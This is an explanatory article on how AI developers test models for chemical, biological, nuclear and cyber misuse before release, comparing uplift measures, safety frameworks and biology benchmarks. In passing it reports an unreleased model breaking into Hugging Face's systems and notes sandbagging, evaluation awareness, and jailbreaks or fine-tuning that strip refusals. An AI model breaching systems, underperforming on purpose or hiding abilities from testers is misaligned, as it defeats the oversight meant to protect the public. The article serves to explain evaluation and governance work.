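# Measuring whether an AI model could help with CBRN or cyber attacks before it is released

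## What is measured, and in which version of the model

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone do grave harm. Most of the attention goes to attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to serious cyber attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. The company tests before release because it can still add safeguards, limit who gets access, or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes practice among the large developers that belong to that industry body. It divides the work into structured tests of what a model can do in a hazardous field and an analysis of what the results imply for risk.

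Developers analyse a model against a capability threshold, which is a level of hazardous ability, set in advance, at which the developer commits to further safeguards or restrictions. Twelve companies published or updated a risk-management framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main thresholds are levels at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each one to give warning before a model reaches it.

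Inherent risk is the risk a model poses before safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Google assesses inherent risk first. It assesses residual risk only if the model reaches a threshold, and otherwise deems the model's risk acceptable. A test that understates the model's ability at the first stage can therefore lead Google to skip the second.

### Uplift and the choice of comparison

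Most thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of a person working with AI and H is the performance of a person working alone. A value of 1 means that the AI gave no help, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it.

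The hard part of calculating uplift is choosing the denominator. In an invented example, someone who has never repaired a sewing machine has to name the fault in each of twenty broken ones from photographs and descriptions. She gets 4 right unaided, 10 with internet search, 12 with an older, free chatbot and 15 with the new model. The new model's uplift is then 3.75 against no help, 1.5 against search and 1.25 against the older chatbot. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also offers a measure of synergy, which uses the better of person alone and AI alone as the denominator. If the new model gets 16 right on its own, synergy is 15/16, or about 0.94, which is below 1 because the beginner's involvement lowers the score.

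A ratio also doesn't show how well people perform in absolute terms. In a test with 20 machines to diagnose, a person who goes from diagnosing 1 to 4 and a person who goes from 5 to 20 both show a fourfold uplift, but only the second can then diagnose them all.

Developers measure uplift against different baselines. Google uses a baseline without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's threshold, which counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Those tools probably include other companies' models, so the threshold becomes harder to meet whenever another company releases a better model. A model that would have met it in January may not meet it in December.

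Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so their uplift figures may not measure the same quantity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four organisations' usage. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, means help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus on CBRN but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the term, but has applied it to differences between one model version and the next.

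### Versions of one model

Developers build a language model in stages, and testers can evaluate it at several of them. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, until the model predicts text well across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so a low score at this stage may mean little. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark can be uninformative before fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to act as an assistant and, normally, to refuse some requests. The developer can also produce a version that complies with nearly every request, which companies call "helpful-only" or "low-refusal". For the release version, the developer then adds classifiers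 that screen requests and answers and block some of them, and monitors accounts.

Switching off outer layers such as filters and monitoring leaves a model's trained refusals in place. A released model with its filters off therefore differs from a helpful-only model, and both differ from the pretrained base model. Testers of dangerous abilities want a model without refusals, filters or monitoring, and the helpful-only version usually comes closest.

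Refusals hide what a model can do. If a model declines forty questions out of a hundred and the grader marks each refusal wrong, the score reflects both the model's ability and its training to refuse. The hidden ability matters because, in the Frontier Model Forum's view, even actors with few resources can reach it through jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the refusals) or basic fine-tuning. Filters raise a separate problem because they run on the developer's servers, so a good result with filters on gives no assurance about a copy of the model on someone else's machine.

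When a company reports testing a model "without safeguards", the meaning is unclear unless the company specifies which safeguards were removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. The two products have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted individuals and organisations can get Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. Even with Mythos, refusals could have lowered results in expert red teaming (where specialists play the attacker), uplift trials and some automated tests, so Anthropic took several of the biological and chemical scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot.

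The helpful-only snapshot used as a substitute was earlier than the model that shipped, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also thinks some weaknesses in scientific judgement may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. Each of these problems would make the released weights look weaker than they are. Anthropic kept the same two-tier arrangement two months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

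Removing refusals is only one part of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during testing. Testers also use better prompts, more computing time per answer, extra training, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. How much elicitation is enough depends on which adversaries the developer is worried about. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching what the relevant adversary could realistically achieve and then adding a margin, because users often find better techniques within months of a release, which can make earlier test results outdated.

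### API models and open-weight models

People can use an API model only through servers run by its developer or a host. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access between fully closed and fully open, including APIs that let customers fine-tune a model without having its weights. For tests of dangerous ability, though, what matters most is whether the weights leave the developer's control.

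While a model's weights stay private, its provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut people off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once the weights are released, no central point exists from which to do any of this. A developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but a user can easily disable them. Trained refusals are a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning can strip them out, and thousands of open-weight text models tuned for that purpose already exist. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim of tamper-resistance is to make removing them onerous.

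Open-weight models also differ in that their developer cannot withdraw them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which Casper and colleagues say is downloaded more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delist a model, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and a release cannot be undone.

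This changes what a developer has to show. For an API model the company can concede that inherent risk is high and argue that its safeguards bring residual risk down. For an open-weight model that argument is much weaker, because residual risk drifts back towards inherent risk as users take the safeguards off. Testing the model before safeguards is then close to testing the product itself. It may not even be enough, since the person who downloads the weights can also train new abilities into them, and Bengio and colleagues accordingly call for additional tests on top of those that closed models get. (Some developers also weigh how much a release adds to what public models already offer.)

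Inherent risk still matters for an API model, because its weights can be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case of such theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Google says it secures its weights because someone who obtained them could remove the safeguards. Inherent risk also matters because open-weight models may soon have similar abilities. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks, so if today's API model has a dangerous ability, people will probably soon be able to download a model that has it too.

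### From a test score to a likelihood of harm

A release decision concerns the harm a model could cause. Judging that harm from a test score takes three inferences: from the score to an ability of the model, from that ability to how much it would help a person (uplift), and from uplift to the likelihood of harm.

A test score can understate or overstate a model's ability. It may be too low because the model refused, the prompts were poor, or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). It may be too high because test questions leaked into the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and this evaluation awareness could leave a dangerous ability undetected. Some tests also cover only a small part of the ability they are meant to measure. Many cyber assessments rely on "capture the flag" exercises, which are security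 puzzles solved by finding a hidden token, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these reflect limited aspects of real threats.

Uplift depends on the user as well as on the model's ability. A beginner can fail to ask the question that would get the right answer, or fail to recognise a wrong one. Anthropic's testers saw the second problem with Mythos 5.1. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who did not know how carried the errors into their later work. A high score on a technical examination therefore does not establish that a novice gains much. A trial that gives the model to one group and withholds it from another measures uplift directly, provided that the comparison group does not secretly use AI.

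The last inference is the longest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes the point that a capability is value-neutral in itself and becomes risky through somebody's intentions and actions; its recommendation is to derive the measure of uplift from an explicit model of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum lists what such a model would have to add: how many people might attempt an attack, how likely they are to try, and how likely they are to succeed under real conditions. In simplified form,

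expected harm = potential actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An uplift trial provides evidence mainly about the third factor, usually by testing a safe substitute for the dangerous task. If the model doubles that factor and nothing else changes, expected harm doubles. But nobody knows the first two factors precisely, so the absolute increase in harm is very uncertain. The trial may also overstate participants' ability, because organisers give them a goal, a workspace and materials that a real attacker would have to find alone. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore treats benchmark scores and uplift results as indirect evidence for the parameters of a risk model.

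Developers often avoid the full calculation by trying to rule risk out early. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to do so. A developer can show that a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. If it can't, it can show that the model lacks an ability that experts consider necessary for an attack. If the model has every such ability, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and test whether people get further with the model than without it. The second method depends on experts identifying the right abilities, because a model that fails at the step they chose may still help with one they overlooked.

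There are six main kinds of evidence. Automated tests give the model fixed questions or tasks that a computer can grade, and they are cheap enough to repeat on every version. In expert-graded exercises, specialists rate attack plans that people drew up with the model's help. Novice trials compare people with little training in the field who have the model with similar people who do not, in tasks done on a computer or in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies with human participants that range from a classroom exercise with about three groups to its own trial with 527 teams. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which testers see whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains its own model towards the hazardous task before release, to estimate how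 far an attacker with the weights could get. Observation after release is the only kind that involves real misuse. The form of release matters here too, because an API provider can study how people use its model, whereas evidence about open-weight models comes from outside testers and from incidents that happen to come to light.

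## How developers word their thresholds and what crossing one triggers

To set a capability threshold, a developer has to decide whose attacks and how much harm it is worried about, what to compare the model's help with, how early it wants a warning, and what it will do when a model crosses the threshold. Each choice can change the outcome for the same model. Advice that is enough for a biology graduate may be useless to someone without that training, so a model crosses a threshold written about graduates earlier than one written about the general public.

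Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The wording specifies who is being helped and the kind of harm, but the people applying the threshold have to decide how much help is "significant" and what to compare it with.

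### Abilities, scenarios and quantified risk

Anthropic's threshold describes whether the model can do something for a certain kind of person. Other developers set out how an attack might unfold and ask whether the model would make a harmful outcome more likely or more severe. A developer could also set a numerical limit on the risk itself, such as a maximum number of extra deaths per year that it expects a release to cause.

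A threshold based on an ability is the easiest of these to test, because testers can build tasks that resemble the ability. But it relies on an earlier judgement that the ability leads to serious harm, and even careful testing won't reveal whether that judgement was wrong. A threshold based on a scenario includes the harm itself, though getting from test results to a verdict then takes a longer argument. A numerical ceiling would let a developer add up risks from different threats and compare them with other hazards that society tolerates, but it would depend on the same uncertain estimates as any calculation of expected harm. None of the thresholds described below takes this form.

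Google words its thresholds in terms of expected harm. A model reaches Google's main CBRN level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google gives no figure for that harm and doesn't publish the scenarios in the framework. The cyber level requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at the same scale. It is even looser because it doesn't specify the type of actor, so it covers both a lone criminal and a state agency.

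### From assessment to acceptance at Google

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The main addition was a "tracked capability level", which sits below the framework's main levels, called critical capability levels. A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that creates a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm. Google has no tracked level for cyber, so a model that could help with many moderately harmful cyber attacks, but not with severe ones, triggers nothing. Google says it may add tracked levels in other fields as its analysis of threats develops.

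Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google carries out a full assessment against every level. The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around the specific threats Google has identified. Google runs them with software tools and extra computing time to approximate the systems people are likely to build on the model. Later versions of the same model get a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To decide this, Google looks at the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores, and may rerun a light version of the tests. Google can also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its governance body accepts the remaining risk.

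If the model reaches no level, Google accepts the risk and the process ends. Google sets alert thresholds for critical levels only, because assessments happen at intervals and a model could pass a critical level between them. If the model crosses an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

When a model reaches a tracked or critical level, Google builds safeguards, tests how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. For a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument, which outsiders could in principle assess, that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A governance body must then approve the external release. For misuse risks, this test of deployment safeguards applies only to external releases, so Google may keep developing the model and using it internally in the meantime.

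Securing the weights is a separate condition. For both CBRN and cyber, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is the second of RAND's five levels plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN uplift are unlikely to be capable of sophisticated theft. For cyber, it concedes that states might want the weights, but it expects automated defence to limit the damage and judges that stricter security would hold back innovation too much. The recommended level for cyber therefore depends on a forecast of how fast defenders will adapt.

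### Two baselines in one framework

Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI to decide whether a model has reached a capability level. When deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, it may also consider how capable and how well protected other public models are. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's model is about as capable and has few safeguards.

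Suppose, with invented numbers, that some kind of attack succeeds in 2% of attempts without generative AI, 8% with a rival's best public model, and 9% with Google's new model. Compared with no generative AI, the new model adds 7 percentage points, so Google would have good reason to treat the capability level as reached. Compared with the rival's model, which attackers can already use, it adds one point. Google could therefore record that the model reached the level, write the safety case, and still release it with lighter safeguards than it would have needed if no comparable model were already public.

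The advantage of this arrangement over a single moving baseline is that the first comparison stays fixed, so a dangerous ability remains on record even if a rival releases a model that also has it, and Google still has to justify its decision in writing. There is also a sensible argument for the second comparison, since strict safeguards on one model burden its legitimate users and stop few attackers if an equally capable model is available without those safeguards.

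The weakness appears when several companies reason the same way. If five developers each release a model in turn that adds one percentage point, the success rate climbs from 8% to 13%, and each can truthfully say its own contribution was small. One careless release can also lower the standard for everyone who follows. Google acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A rival's API model is also an unreliable reference point because its owner may later add safeguards or withdraw it, whereas openly released weights stay available.

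Google can waive the recommended security level for its own open-weight models if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It must still find the residual risk acceptable. For a downloadable model past a critical level, it would have to argue mostly that the release adds little to what is already public. To test that claim, evaluators would need two comparison groups, one without generative AI and one with the best public model. A trial with only the first group can show that the model reached the level, but not how much its release would add.

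### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical risks if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. Novices are defined as people with a basic relevant technical background. The Critical level covers, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research and sets no thresholds for them, while Google's CBRN level covers all four kinds of weapon.

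In cyber, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Testers can look for this ability without recruiting human participants because the model acts alone, whereas the biological High level depends on what a novice can do with the model's help.

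OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The gap became pressing in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. In September it concluded that Astra had that ability.

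Eleven days after the first of those announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the text dated from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching the critical levels it described. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes steps the company took in place of a prepared response, including pausing about two weeks of training and making continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework when it classified Astra in September.

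The August announcement also shows why the burden of proof matters. More than three weeks passed between "we cannot rule it out" and "we believe the model meets it." A developer that acts on the first finding will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but waiting for the second may mean handling a dangerous model as if it were safe in the meantime.

### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then revised it four times by July, when version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2.

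The higher of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic is unusually specific about both the team and the baseline for comparison. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Like OpenAI's baseline, it stays fixed however many strong models appear later. But testers can't fully recreate 2023 conditions, because people have gained experience with newer tools and ordinary search engines now return AI-written answers.

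Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks. The company still puts extra cyber safeguards on its general-release models, but its policy contains no written level of cyber ability that outsiders could hold it to.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed considerably. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors in one column, and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second column unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried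 on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry, because it expects its existing protections to meet the industry standard. These protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests, vetting of users who get exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. At the higher threshold, its plans and recommendations differ. Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to make a strong case that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. Meeting that standard would probably require about the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend at least its current level of protection to more kinds of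 use and to brief policymakers on the most worrying threats.

In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own fall short. But "highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating research, so crossing a biological threshold alone triggers neither commitment. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

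Anthropic allows for marginal risk more openly than Google does. If it judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, but justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway, its published risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain what part the comparison played in the decision. If the argument plays a major part, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, however small its share of the total. These rules don't prevent risk from rising through a series of small increases, but they should make the rise visible.

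### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by a model's abilities, compared with what else is public. A model crosses the CBRN threshold if it can provide expert-level, interactive instruction that gives a non-expert material uplift, beyond other public research and tools, towards reliably producing and using a weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if a moderately skilled person could use it to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon says it won't deploy a model past either threshold without appropriate safeguards. It also has a numerical decision rule for judging attack plans that people write with the model's help.

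Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each field. Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks, then closely examines only those that show signs of a dangerous ability. This saves effort but makes the outcome depend on the screening test. A high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigation before deployment. Microsoft also considers how much the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models.

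Meta based the thresholds in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) on outcomes. It began with catastrophes it wanted to prevent, identified scenarios that could cause them, and asked what a model would contribute. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk, Meta classed it as critical and would stop development. If a model gave significant uplift without making the scenario possible, Meta classed it as high risk and would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold the most demanding of the comparisons, because a model cannot meet it, however capable it is, once any other available tool makes the same attack possible.

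| Developer | What the developer compares the model with | What follows when a model crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No generative AI | Safeguards, a safety case and approval before outside release |
| OpenAI | Tools of 2021 (biology and chemistry, High) | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | AI of 2023 (higher threshold); unstated for the lower | Keeps or extends present protections; recommends more to the industry |
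| Amazon | Public research and tools | No deployment without safeguards |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models | Further review and mitigation before deployment |
| Meta (2025) | What is possible without the model | High: no release. Critical: development stops |

The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if the companies agree on every test result. For example, if public models already give novices most of the help that a new model does, the new model may still reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology but fall far short of Amazon's.

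### Safety margins

A margin has to cover the progress a model makes between tests and any ability the testers failed to bring out. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to set the margin as a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, tripling both the computing power and the efficiency increases effective compute ninefold.

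Anthropic was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months. If the warning line was set at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear, a model just under the line at one test would have reached at most two-thirds of that level by the next, provided that Anthropic kept to the fourfold interval. The line was hard to place because Anthropic had to predict how much effective compute it would take for an ability nobody had yet seen to appear.

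Anthropic couldn't make that prediction reliably. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged the danger from these lapses to be minimal. It replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It also extended the time limit between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

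Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, but it doesn't publish how far below. It can test more often or adjust the threshold when progress speeds up. It can also reset the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it decides that the critical level is still far off and the risk is acceptable. Resetting is reasonable when the original threshold was a guess, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Google corrected a guess or moved the threshold because a model had reached it.

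### What outside reviewers found

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in 2025 and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already used by any of the twelve would have scored 52%, so closing much of the shortfall would have required no new science. The reviewers found that companies generally set no quantitative limit on the risk they would accept and did not specify which capabilities would lead them to pause development.

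Very few thresholds specify what test result would show that a model had crossed them. The AI Lab Watch critique found no details of the capability tests in OpenAI's framework. Google gives no score for any of its alert thresholds, which may draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security recommendation, but concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic says it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

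In 2024, Anthropic abandoned tests specified in advance. It argued that they may miss new risks or be triggered long before the real danger, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Developers now have to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. This is a fair argument for flexibility, because a score chosen two years ago on a benchmark that every new model now passes would be useless. But flexibility also lets a company choose its evidence after seeing the results, and commercial pressure on that choice is greatest just before a release. A published score below which a model counts as safe would remove some of that freedom and still leave the harder cases to judgement.

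### Legal duties

Developers wrote these frameworks as voluntary policies, and lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI traces their influence in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies may sign the accompanying Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. Each company sets its own levels. The risks that signatories must assess include CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four as headings. It is separate from the *Preparedness Framework* and has its own risk tiers and procedure for accepting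 risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a new frontier model. The law lets developers choose the thresholds and tests, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the statutory definition in a separate compliance document. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law while remaining below every threshold in Anthropic's policy.

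The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to implement it. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

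## Automated tests of biology and chemistry

Once a developer has defined a threshold for biological weapons, it needs a quick way to check whether a new model is close to that threshold. Developers usually begin with automated tests because they can run them without recruiting participants or booking a laboratory. They can also run the same tests on competitors' models.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, shows how quickly such tests can be done. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new flagship model on October 26. It delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. A laboratory trial with novices would hardly have fitted into those three weeks.

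### How a test is built and marked

Test builders first decide which ability to measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company focuses on what specialists see as the main bottlenecks to a biological or chemical attack, and on how these differ between, for example, a lone attacker and a state programme. Specialists then write questions that require knowledge similar to what an attack would require, often leaving out the openly dangerous material, and other specialists check them. Builders may keep the questions private so that they don't leak into training data.

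The answer format has a large effect on the score. On an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options, a guesser is right 20% of the time. In the multi-select format, any number of the statements may be correct, and the test-taker has to mark all the correct ones and no others. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a guesser gets full marks about 3% of the time. A test-taker who judges each statement correctly with a probability of 75% gets full marks on only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of such questions, if errors on different statements are independent.

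Open-ended tasks need a marking scheme. OpenAI built LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks, to measure how useful a model is to working biologists. Its marking scheme has 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task, so a model can earn partial credit. OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, averaged 0.576 out of 1 but passed 36.1% of the tasks, so the same answers look middling by average score and poor by pass rate.

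Test developers also give the questions to human experts, because a model's score of 40% means little without an expert score to compare it with. The comparison depends on who the experts were, which tools they could use, and whether the questions fell within their field.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio helped to build. Its questions cover practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require images. The model's developers ran only the 107 text questions, and they warn readers not to treat results on these as results on the whole test.

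In April 2025, the VCT's builders reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test. The comparison was demanding because the experts could use the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialities. But o3 got only about 44% of the questions right. The experts averaged about 22%, partly because multi-select questions give no marks for a partly correct answer.

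Later models outscored experts by more. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release model with its biology filters off, and the model beat all the expert scores on SecureBio's fixed-question tests. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, the experts would have judged about 74% of individual statements correctly and the model about 91%. The model is well ahead on either measure, but the marking rule explains part of the nearly threefold gap in the published scores.

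GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a revised version that is harder to answer correctly by using shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. The matching scores suggest that shortcuts contributed little to the original result.

SecureBio ran these tests with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. The model could still refuse, so SecureBio excluded refused questions from the score. If a model refuses 50 of 200 questions and gets 90 of the other 150 right, it scores 60% by this method and 45% if refusals count as errors. The 60% figure is closer to the model's ability, although it will be inaccurate if the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest. SecureBio points out that this score doesn't measure how much help users get with the safeguards on.

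### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure further progress. For its early indicators of dangerous ability, Microsoft tries to avoid this by choosing tests on which the best models typically score below 70%.

At 61%, the VCT would still qualify, but it has lost much of its value because leading models no longer score below the expert baseline. Developers could once cite such a score as evidence that a model lacked expert knowledge of practical virology. Scores above 61% can still show that one model is better than another, but no human has scored that high, so it is hard to tell what a further gain would mean for an attacker.

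Small gains are also hard to tell from noise. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions of the VCT. It did slightly better on a test about human pathogens but worse on two others, in molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. If the 279 questions are treated as a sample of those virologists might have asked, a score of 61% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Comparing two models on the same questions narrows the margin somewhat, but a three-point gain is still weak evidence of greater ability. SecureBio called the changes mixed and saw no distinct step up.

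The highest attainable score may be well below 100%, because some questions have faulty answers or no reachable answer. OpenAI found that one of its tests of AI research skills contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. For another test in that field, the company kept the most informative tasks and replaced the saturated ones with problems published in 2025 and 2026. Replacing tasks keeps a test useful, but scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one. That may be why developers also keep running older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) still lists a multi-select virology test among its eight tests of biological and chemical risk.

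### The tests that OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the company's biology tests by purpose. Some help decide whether a model has reached the High level (roughly, helping a novice with a known pathogen), others concern the Critical level (helping an expert with a new one), and the rest are for information. Stephen Turner, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, picked out three unfamiliar tests in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

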